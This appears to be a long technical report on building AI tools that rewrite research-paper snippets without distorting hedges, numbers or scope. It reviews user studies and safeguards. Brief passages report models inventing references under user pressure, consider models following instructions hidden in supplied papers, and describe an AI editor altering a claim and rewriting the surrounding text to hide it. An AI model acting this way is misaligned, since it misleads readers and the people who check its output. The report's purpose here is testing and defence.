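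Researchers could test this directly by adapting the design of *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), in which 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report about it. By replacing the account with a paper and the report with a faulty rewrite of that paper, they could measure which version of each detail readers remembered.

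### Square brackets around added words

Editors have long used square brackets to mark words they add to a quotation, and Newman and colleagues say tools should do the same. With brackets, the drug X rewrite becomes: *[20 mg of drug X] may have reduced relapse [among 84 adults with mild disease treated for 12 weeks], although the difference was smaller than in the earlier trial [by Baker and colleagues].* The brackets show readers which 19 of the 33 words were added and need checking. Without them, the whole sentence would look like the authors' wording.

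Models don't always place the brackets correctly. Two of the paper's authors reviewed the 2023 system's output and found edits outside brackets in 24% of its rewrites, compared with 5% of rewrites by people. The sample was small, and a current model would probably do better. Still, even one missing pair can mislead readers, because those who see some additions in brackets will assume that everything else comes from the source.

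A tool can avoid this problem by using an ordinary program, rather than the model, to place the brackets. The program can compare the snippet with the rewrite word by word and mark every difference, such as "12 weeks" appearing in only one of them.

Brackets also fail to show what the model deleted, and placing them better doesn't solve this. If the model drops "may have" and writes "[20 mg of drug X] reduced relapse", every word outside the brackets comes from the snippet, but the hedge is gone. Newman and colleagues therefore require tools to show added, removed and modified text. A tool could show the deleted words crossed out, although a heavily edited sentence would be hard to read.

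Even perfectly placed brackets show only which words are the authors' and which are the model's. They don't show whether "84 adults" is correct or where in the paper to check it.

### The original sentence and the paragraph around it

Showing the original sentence beside the rewrite lets readers see what was deleted. A reader who sees "It may have reduced relapse in this group" next to "20 mg of drug X reduced relapse" can spot the missing hedge without opening the paper. This is probably the easiest way to protect against lost hedges and changed verbs, because the tool already has the original sentence.

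But people who have both texts can still compare them poorly. In *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024), 20 people answered questions about doctors' notes using AI summaries that contained errors. When they had the notes and the summaries but no links between them, they answered correctly only 12.5% of the time, even though the notes were typically about 300 words long. Comparing two single sentences should be much easier, but nobody seems to have tested this.

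Readers also can't check what the rewrite adds by looking only at the original sentence. A button that opens the surrounding paragraph can help, especially when a condition is stated one sentence earlier, but understanding most scientific snippets also requires information from outside that paragraph.

Opening a paper at the relevant passage seems to encourage further reading. Six of the 15 participants in *Attribution Gradients* clearly engaged with other parts of a paper after opening it to see one excerpt, by scrolling or clicking on other highlighted passages. One said they found themselves "reading the source itself". A pop-up containing a single paragraph would offer less opportunity for this than the full paper with the paragraph highlighted.

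Spitale and Germani (*eLife*, 2026) proposed reporting how much context was removed. For the drug X snippet, the tool might note that it had taken one sentence from a discussion of several paragraphs. This could prompt some readers to open the paper, but the amount removed doesn't show whether the omission is serious. Leaving out three pages of background may not matter, while leaving out "in patients with mild disease" changes who the finding applies to. A note about removed context also doesn't show whether the added context is right.

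### Links from phrases to passages

Phrase-level links connect each added detail to the relevant part of the paper. In the drug X rewrite, "12 weeks" would link to the methods section and "84 adults" to the table of results, so the reader wouldn't have to search for them.

Kambhamettu, Flores and Head built this kind of link for medical notes. They had GPT-4 summarize a note, split the summary into small claims, and match each claim with a passage in the note. When a reader moves the cursor over a phrase in the summary, the matching passage lights up. The links also work from the note to the summary.

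A link can help readers catch an error as well as confirm a correct claim. In one summary, the doctor requests additional tests to monitor a patient's blood pressure. But the linked line in the note describes the high blood pressure as stable, so a reader who follows the link has a good chance of noticing the conflict.

Each participant answered four questions about summaries containing real GPT-4 errors and four about summaries that doctors had verified. They had links for half of each set.

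| Type of summary | Correct without links | Correct with links |
|---|---|---|
| Contained errors | 12.5% | 70% |
| Verified by doctors | 75% | 90% |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. With faulty summaries, the links also cut the average time per question from 2.9 to 1.8 minutes. The improvement is very large, but each percentage is based on only 40 answers, and the questions were deliberately tricky. An answer also counted as wrong if it missed any of the correct options among the five listed.

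More worryingly, participants reported about the same confidence with and without links, even though most of their answers about faulty summaries were wrong when they had no links. People who misread a source because of a bad summary may feel no need to check it again.

When participants read their own medical notes with the links, three went through the linked passages exhaustively, and two used the links in both directions, largely to check the summary. Others used the links to navigate the note or to understand technical terms. All 20 agreed that they would use the interface for their notes in future, but this does not mean they would use it to verify claims, even though checking takes only a movement of the cursor.

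*Attribution Gradients* tested a larger set of aids on scientific papers. After reviewing the evidence, participants rewrote the AI's claim from memory to reflect what they had read. A doctoral student graded the revisions without knowing which interface each person had used.

| Result | Chatbot with the papers | Attribution gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | 2.87 | 4.00 |
| Faithfulness to the evidence | 2.87 | 4.00 |
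| Factual correctness | 3.07 | 4.13 |
| Specificity about the effect | 2.60 | 3.93 |
| Evidence correctly recalled or ruled out | 17.3% | 51.3% |

All of these differences were statistically significant. The recall result needs some caution because the researchers used the new interface to choose the test items, and they counted "I don't recall" as wrong. When participants gave an answer other than "I don't recall", they were right roughly 85% of the time with attribution gradients and 43% with the chatbot. The grades for the revised claims are better evidence, and they are directly relevant to stand-alone rewriting because participants were trying to write a claim that matched its sources.

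Participants had the list of atomic claims, the sorting into supporting and contradicting evidence, the excerpts and the links all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these helped. The most relevant feature for stand-alone rewrites may be the one that follows citations. If an excerpt relies on another paper, the reader can expand it to see passages from that paper, and 12 of the 15 participants did so. This would help readers check a rewrite that takes its finding from one paper and its background from another.

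The feature depends on having the cited papers. Even after looking up some references by hand, the researchers could cover only 74.5% of the sources mentioned in these excerpts. They also say their system is too slow for existing AI search products. PaperTrail is slow too, taking about 90 seconds per question on average, although participants could avoid the wait by choosing prepared questions.

### Links that reassure people who never open them

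A link can make a claim look well supported to someone who doesn't follow it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues note that citations can increase people's trust in a model's answer, even though models sometimes invent citations or misrepresent the sources they cite. They also describe an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people who haven't checked the evidence overestimate how well they understand something.

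Links made by a model can be wrong too. Doctors checked 159 links from *Traceable Text* and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect. Most of the incorrect links came from errors in the summary itself. The model matched phrases with passages after writing the summary, so a link showed where support might be, not which passage the model had used. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head warn that a link to an unrelated passage could lead readers to overestimate a claim's accuracy. Having experts check everything would reduce this risk, but checking each summary, typically about 150 words long, took them 10 to 25 minutes.

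Explanations may be riskier than links to sources. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources that people could verify reduced their reliance on incorrect ones. The attribution gradients interface shows source passages alongside short explanations, which a model writes to make each passage understandable out of context. Each explanation is close to another stand-alone rewrite, so it could misstate the passage in the same ways.

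The user studies provide little evidence about how unopened links affect readers, because participants were there to answer questions, review evidence or correct a draft. PaperTrail lowered trust, which suggests that detailed source information doesn't always reassure people, but its display also drew attention to problems. To measure whether an unopened link makes a faulty rewrite more believable, researchers would need to show people the same rewrite with and without a link, give them no instruction to check it, and compare how many in each group believed it.

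A tool can avoid making unsupported details look supported. Traceable Text leaves a phrase unhighlighted if the model finds no matching passage, but readers can easily overlook a missing highlight. If a tool can't find support for "12 weeks", a visible label on those words would be harder to miss.

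## How can a tool keep its rewrites from altering claims?

The surest way to keep a model from altering a claim is to leave the original sentence unchanged and supply context separately, either by showing more of the surrounding text or by adding explanatory notes beside it. When readers need a rewrite, builders can limit what the model may change and use ordinary software to enforce some of those limits. Almost none of the evidence on these safeguards comes from stand-alone rewrites of research papers.

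### Leaving the sentence alone

For the drug X snippet, a tool could print "It may have reduced relapse in this group" unchanged and add a note in the margin: *This group: 84 adults with mild disease, treated for 12 weeks.* The note could be wrong, as could a phrase added in a rewrite. But a note can't remove "may" from the quotation, and readers won't mistake it for the paper's wording.

The drawback is that readers have more to read and must put the pieces together themselves. A longer quotation also often fails to supply the missing information, which for most scientific snippets is outside the surrounding paragraph. Notes can cover more, but a sentence with six notes is tiring to read.

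*Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing whether added context helps readers check a text. Raters judged whether a system had correctly answered 470 questions about short passages, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the passage, another saw it with the key sentence highlighted, and a third saw the highlighting plus bracketed explanations, such as "the grieving goddess [Astarte]".

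Raters who saw the plain passage took a median of 322 seconds to answer five questions. Highlighting saved about 21 seconds, and highlighting with brackets saved about 36. Both aids also made raters more accurate. If raters with the plain passage were right 70% of the time, the estimates would correspond to about 75% with highlighting alone and 73% with highlighting and brackets. The differences between the two aids could easily be due to chance, so adding brackets had no clear benefit. But every rater could read the whole passage, which was far shorter than a research paper.

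A tool has little reason to rewrite a snippet when the reader has the paper open beside it and can see from the previous sentence what "it" refers to. Rewriting is more useful when the snippet appears in a list of search results, or when a program has to compare the claim with others. A tool can decide whether to rewrite each snippet separately. *FaithLens* (2025), a system for detecting hallucinations, prompts a model to first check whether a claim already stands alone, and to revise it only if it doesn't, changing as little as possible.

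### Refusing to guess

A tool can extract nothing from a sentence when the source doesn't settle what it means, since any rewrite would be a guess. Claimify, which Dasha Metropolitansky and Jonathan Larson of Microsoft Research present in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, is designed to do this.

Claimify has a language model process a chatbot's answer one sentence at a time. The model first removes uncheckable content, such as opinions. It then looks for ambiguity in what a word refers to or in how the sentence is structured. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies made progress in both fields, or that each made progress in one.

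Claimify lets its model resolve an ambiguity only if a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning, given the user's question and the five preceding sentences. If those sentences say that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, readers would agree. If they describe both companies only as "environmental pioneers", readers wouldn't, and Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. The model makes each of these decisions three times, and the sentence continues only if it passes at least twice. In the last step, the model splits what remains into claims and usually puts inferred words in brackets.

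Under a similar rule, the model may expand an abbreviation only if the question or context gives the full form. A model that obeyed this rule wouldn't expand "BVI noise" to "Boundary Value Problem".

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other methods on 396 chatbot answers, using GPT-4o throughout. DnD, a method by Wanner and colleagues, splits a text and adds context in one step.

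| Method | Claims that follow from the source | Checkable details covered | Claims with enough context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 78.4% |

VeriScore matched Claimify on faithfulness, but it left out nearly half of the details. GPT-4o judged whether claims followed from the source, and its judgments matched the researchers' on 75 of the 80 claims they checked.

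Claimify's refusal to guess probably contributed little to its score. Judging by the numbers of excluded sentences, the ambiguity rule removed only about 1% of otherwise usable sentences. Metropolitansky and Larson did not measure how accurately the model detects ambiguity, leaving that to future work. Snippets from papers may be ambiguous more often, because the text that explains them is often far away in the paper.

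Claimify's step for removing uncheckable content would be harmful in a research tool. It discarded the sentence "This could revolutionize transplantation, wound healing, organ function and lifespan" because "could" made it speculative. That makes sense for fact-checking, but many research findings contain a hedge, and the step might also discard "may have reduced relapse". A research tool could use the ambiguity rule without this step. Refusing to rewrite an ambiguous sentence would also lose less information there, because the tool could show the original snippet, whereas Claimify drops the claim.

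Builders can also train a model to decline to rewrite some sentences. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a small model that can return "cannot be decontextualized" instead of a rewrite. During training, another model scored each claim on a checklist that included whether it kept all necessary qualifiers and added nothing unsupported. Fact-checking with the trained model scored 2.58 F1 points higher (on a scale of 0 to 100) than with the same model given only a prompt. That score covers the whole fact-checking process and doesn't measure how often rewrites lost a qualifier.

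### How much context is enough?

People often disagree about whether a claim has enough context. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore ask whether more context would change a fact-checker's verdict.

Their example claim, that John Smith supports government regulations, comes from a sentence about a podcast episode on electric vehicles, in which Smith's views clashed with Jane Doe's free-market ones. Evidence that Smith opposes regulating AI counts against the claim as written, but wouldn't if the claim mentioned the episode. The claim needed to include this context because it changes the verdict.

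Another of their claims, by contrast, is that "the court" helped George W. Bush become president when it stopped the recount in Florida. The claim doesn't name the court, but only the US Supreme Court fits, so adding the name wouldn't change the verdict on the claim.

In the test, a model writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible. A program searches for evidence for each version separately, and a model then judges whether the evidence supports them. With Google as the search engine, the verdict differed between the two versions for 11.5% of Claimify's claims. Another 7.9% failed because the evidence for the short version didn't support the full one. For instance, a page about a building architect named Miller could seem to confirm that "Miller has been described as an architect", when the source had called Stephen Miller the architect of an immigration policy.

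For drug X, the test would probably support keeping "with mild disease", because a search without that phrase could find trials in which the drug didn't help severely ill patients. Adding "a tablet taken once a day" probably wouldn't change the verdict, so the rewrite can leave it out. A builder can therefore use the test to measure minimality.

However, the test doesn't measure whether a reader would understand the claim, and an unlucky search can change a verdict. Running it on every snippet would also be slow. The evaluations in the Claimify study took about 145 hours of computing in total, while producing the outputs for every method took about 10 hours. A builder could instead use the test to decide which kinds of detail to add, then list those kinds in the tool's instructions.

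### Rules in the prompt

Prompt rules can stop models from adding unsupported material, but they are less reliable at protecting hedges. In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) propose a writing system in which a revision may improve a text's style but may not change its claims without the author's approval. They call this evidence-locked revision.

To test it, they gave two OpenAI models three carefully hedged paragraphs, along with the data behind them. The models had to make each paragraph "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". A program counted as altered any revision that added an unsupported number or a promotional word such as "dramatically", or that had fewer hedging words than the original.

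| Model | Altered, ordinary prompt | Altered, with rules | Hedges lost per revision, ordinary prompt | Hedges lost per revision, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30 of 30 | 19 of 30 (63%) | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 (60%) | 3.7 | 0.7 |

With the rules, neither model added promotional words, and the remaining alterations were lost hedges. One likely reason is that the rules don't mention hedges. They require the model to cite only the papers provided, invent nothing, and mark gaps with a placeholder, and they warn of rejection if it cites anything else. Adding a rule about hedges might help, but instructions to preserve certainty only partly solved the problem for Belem and colleagues.

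This was a small, preliminary test. Jha and colleagues made up the paragraphs and the data, and the program only counted words, so it would penalise a model for replacing a hedge with an equivalent phrase it didn't count, but wouldn't detect when a hedge had moved from one claim to another. The request for a "compelling" paragraph also encouraged stronger claims, unlike a request for a stand-alone rewrite. Both models are well behind current ones.

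The rules worked better when information was missing. In another preliminary test, the models had to report five findings from a table that lacked the data for two of them. Without the rules, GPT-4o mini invented a number for all 60 missing findings, and GPT-5.2 did so for 22 of 30. With the rules, GPT-4o mini invented 16 numbers and GPT-5.2 none, and the models marked the other gaps with placeholders. A rewriting tool likewise needs to mark the gap when a paper doesn't state how long a treatment lasted.

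User pressure could undo this. When the user replied that an editor wouldn't accept placeholders for missing citations, GPT-4o mini filled 26 of 36 gaps with invented or unapproved references, while GPT-5.2 filled 2 of 24. Neither model obeyed a false instruction hidden in the supplied literature, which matters because research tools process documents that anyone could have written.

### Limits that software can enforce

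A program can block any rewrite that breaks a rule, even when the model doesn't follow its prompt. Jha and colleagues suggest that preventing the remaining alterations will probably require such a program, which they haven't yet built.

Models make mistakes even when they only have to copy. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked models to return the exact passage in a biomedical article that described a detail such as the sample or the statistical analysis. GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each returned exactly the right text for 80% of 145 requests, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so for 77%. Some of the failures were accurate quotations that stopped a sentence too early.

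Three small open models averaged 62%. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 86% with a program that proposes a stretch of source text, compares it word by word with the model's own predictions, and determines where the copy should end. A cruder program that always copied the longest match scored 12%, because it couldn't reliably identify where a passage should start or stop.

A research tool can avoid altering claims by having the model identify a passage and a program copy it. The software developer Simon Willison describes this approach, which Matt Yeung named "deterministic quoting". The model can still choose the wrong passage, but it can't change the words.

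A program could list every number, hedge, negation and reporting verb in a snippet and reject any rewrite that leaves any of them out. This check is only a proposal, although Jha and colleagues used a similar comparison to score revisions. The check would wrongly reject some good rewrites, such as one that changes "0.37" to "37%".

**Insertions only.** A stricter rule allows the model to add words but not to delete or replace any. The drug X snippet would become: *It [20 mg of drug X] may have reduced relapse in this group [84 adults with mild disease treated for 12 weeks], although the difference was smaller than in the earlier trial [by Baker and colleagues] [12].*

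Eisenstein and colleagues tested this format in 2022. Their trained model left the original text intact in more than 96% of sentences. In the set with longer passages, though, every sentence was intact in only 73% of passages. Most of the errors were small, such as a missing full stop. They didn't force the model to follow the format, but a program can do so by deleting the insertions and comparing what remains with the source. If anything differs, the tool rejects the rewrite. (The program needs its own marks for insertions, since snippets often contain brackets already, like the "[12]" here.)

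This check guarantees that "may" stays in the sentence, but the rewritten sentence can be clumsy. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger model to train theirs, and one of the larger model's sentences begins "Despite this", followed by a 21-word explanation in brackets. The format also can't remove a leftover "For instance", and the inserted text can still be false.

A tool can require a source passage for each detail a model inserts. This should stop the model from adding details from memory, but nobody appears to have measured how many false insertions it prevents in research papers. *From Articles to Premises* provides some indirect support, since models that first chose a sentence from a fact-checking article and then rewrote it seemed more faithful than models that extracted claims freely. However, the paper's faithfulness score penalises near-verbatim copying, which a research tool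 should encourage.

A tool could generate several rewrites and show one that passes every check. Claimify's votes are a related method, but nobody has tested their effect separately. Retrying is most dangerous with difficult snippets, where most candidates alter the claim. Suppose 90% of the candidates for a snippet alter its claim, and a checker approves 20% of the altered ones and 90% of the good ones. Out of 100 candidates, it would approve 18 altered rewrites and 9 good ones. If the tool makes one attempt and shows the original when the checker rejects it, readers will see an altered rewrite 18% of the time. If it keeps trying until the checker approves something, they will see one 67% of the time. A tool should therefore treat repeated rejections as a reason to show the original snippet.

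### What current tools do

Some current tools show the source text beside the model's wording. According to the guide for Asta, a research assistant from the research institute Ai2, its reports include in-line citations and excerpts from the papers for verification. Ai2 (2025) announced the same kind of excerpts for ScholarQA, an experimental tool that answers questions using several papers. Excerpts let readers see the original wording, but an excerpt that begins with "It" still needs context.

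Companies that sell access to language models also offer features for linking text to sources. Anthropic's *Citations*, a page of technical documentation, describes how Claude can return an answer in pieces, each with the source text cited for it and the location of that text, given as a range of characters in a plain text file or a range of pages in a PDF. The software copies the quoted text from the document, so the model doesn't have to retype it. In one version of the page, Anthropic guarantees that these citations point to real places in the documents, but a real passage may still not support the claim attached to it.

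With this feature, Claude can't cite images, so a number that appears only in a figure or a scanned page will have no source. It also can't cite a title that the builder supplies separately from the document's text, which is a problem if the drug's name appears only in the title.

The documentation also describes how to extract several facts with a citation for each. The builder asks the model for one line per fact, then has a program check that every line has both a value and a citation, because Anthropic doesn't guarantee either. This would suit a rewriting tool that needs to find a drug, a dose and a duration.

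### The drug X snippet in a complete design

Nobody appears to have tested all these safeguards together, but a tool could combine them as follows.

The tool first has a model decide whether the drug X snippet stands alone. The snippet doesn't, because "it", "this group" and "the earlier trial" are unexplained. If the surrounding paragraph explained all three, the tool would show that paragraph and stop. Here, the dose and duration are in the methods section, so the tool continues.

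A model then lists the missing details: the drug, dose, number of adults, severity, duration and earlier research team. The builder has already used the verdict test to decide which kinds of detail to list. The model finds each missing detail and cites a passage for it, and a program rejects any detail without a citation. Because a paper may report more than one trial, the model also records which trial each passage describes, and the program checks that the trials match.

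If the paper doesn't make clear whether "this group" means the 87 adults treated or the 84 analysed, the tool leaves those words unchanged and shows both numbers in a note. Otherwise, a program inserts the details into the original sentence, producing the bracketed version above without a model retyping the snippet.

A model from another company checks each rewrite against the snippet and the cited passages, using a checklist that counts a change in certainty, scope or causation as a change to the claim. If the model approves the rewrite, readers see the added words in a different colour, each linked to its source passage. If it rejects two attempts, the tool shows the snippet with its surrounding paragraph instead.

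| Stage | Error it targets | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to rewrite | Needless changes | A snippet that looks complete but lacks a condition |
| List the missing details | Too much or too little context | An unusual condition that isn't on the list |
| Find a passage for each | Details from memory | A passage about the wrong trial, with the wrong label |
| Leave ambiguous words alone | Guessed referents | A wrong reading that seems obvious |
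| Insert details by program | Lost hedges, changed numbers and verbs | A broad insertion, such as "this group [patients with mild disease]" |
| Check with another model | Broadened claims, details that don't belong together | Errors that both models miss |
| Show additions and links | Additions mistaken for the authors' words | An error behind a link that nobody opens |

This design is much better at preserving the snippet's own words than at preventing errors in the insertions. A program can confirm that "may" is still there, but not that "this group" means the 84 adults. Wrong referents would therefore probably be the most serious remaining problem.

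The design also needs several model calls for each snippet, so it would cost far more than the extraction Karimov and colleagues ran on abstracts. A search tool could limit the cost by rewriting a snippet only when a reader asks for an explanation.

### Testing before release

A builder needs to know which errors the checks miss and how often the finished tool makes errors. To learn the first, the builder can take rewrites that people have compared with the full papers and found faithful, and make copies with one planted error each. The errors should cover at least the eight kinds in the original drug X table, from a wrong referent to false background. The builder should also run the checks on some unchanged rewrites to measure how often the checks reject faithful ones.

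Some planted errors should involve several matching changes. Kaliutau suggests that an AI editor might alter a claim and then rewrite the rest of the passage to fit. For drug X, a tester could replace the number of adults and the duration with those of another trial in the same paper. A checker that looks only for inconsistencies would miss this error.

The tool's builder should report a separate error rate for each kind of change, counting only the rewrites in which that change could occur. For example, if 100 of 1,000 snippets contain a hedge and the tool drops 20 of those hedges, the error rate is 2% across all rewrites but 20% across rewrites of hedged snippets.

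Planted changes don't show how often the tool makes errors, so people also need to compare a random sample of its real rewrites with the papers. If reviewers find no errors of one kind in n rewrites, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If they find no wrong referents in 100 rewrites, for example, the rate could still be 3%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 rewrites. The sample should include several fields and plenty of snippets whose missing context is far from the snippet or in a cited paper.

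Reviewers also need instructions suited to this task. Wu and colleagues told their annotators to accept differences in tone and emphasis, but to reject a rewrite that added, removed or changed a factual detail. A reviewer following these instructions might accept the removal of "may" as a difference in tone, and would have to reject any stand-alone rewrite that adds a detail, even a necessary one. Reviewers should instead treat certainty as part of the claim, and accept an added detail only after finding it in the source.

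Error rates mean little unless the builder also reports how often the tool declines to rewrite, because a tool that rewrites only the easiest 10% of snippets will make few errors. The tests should include papers that contain hidden instructions to the model, and the builder should repeat the tests whenever the model or prompt changes.

Finally, the builder should test whether the rewrites help readers enough to justify the risk. The experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues is a good template. One group of researchers would see the original snippet highlighted in its paragraph, and another would see the tool's rewrite, sometimes with a planted error. Both groups would answer questions about what the paper found. If the rewrites don't make readers faster or more accurate, the tool should show the highlighted paragraph instead.
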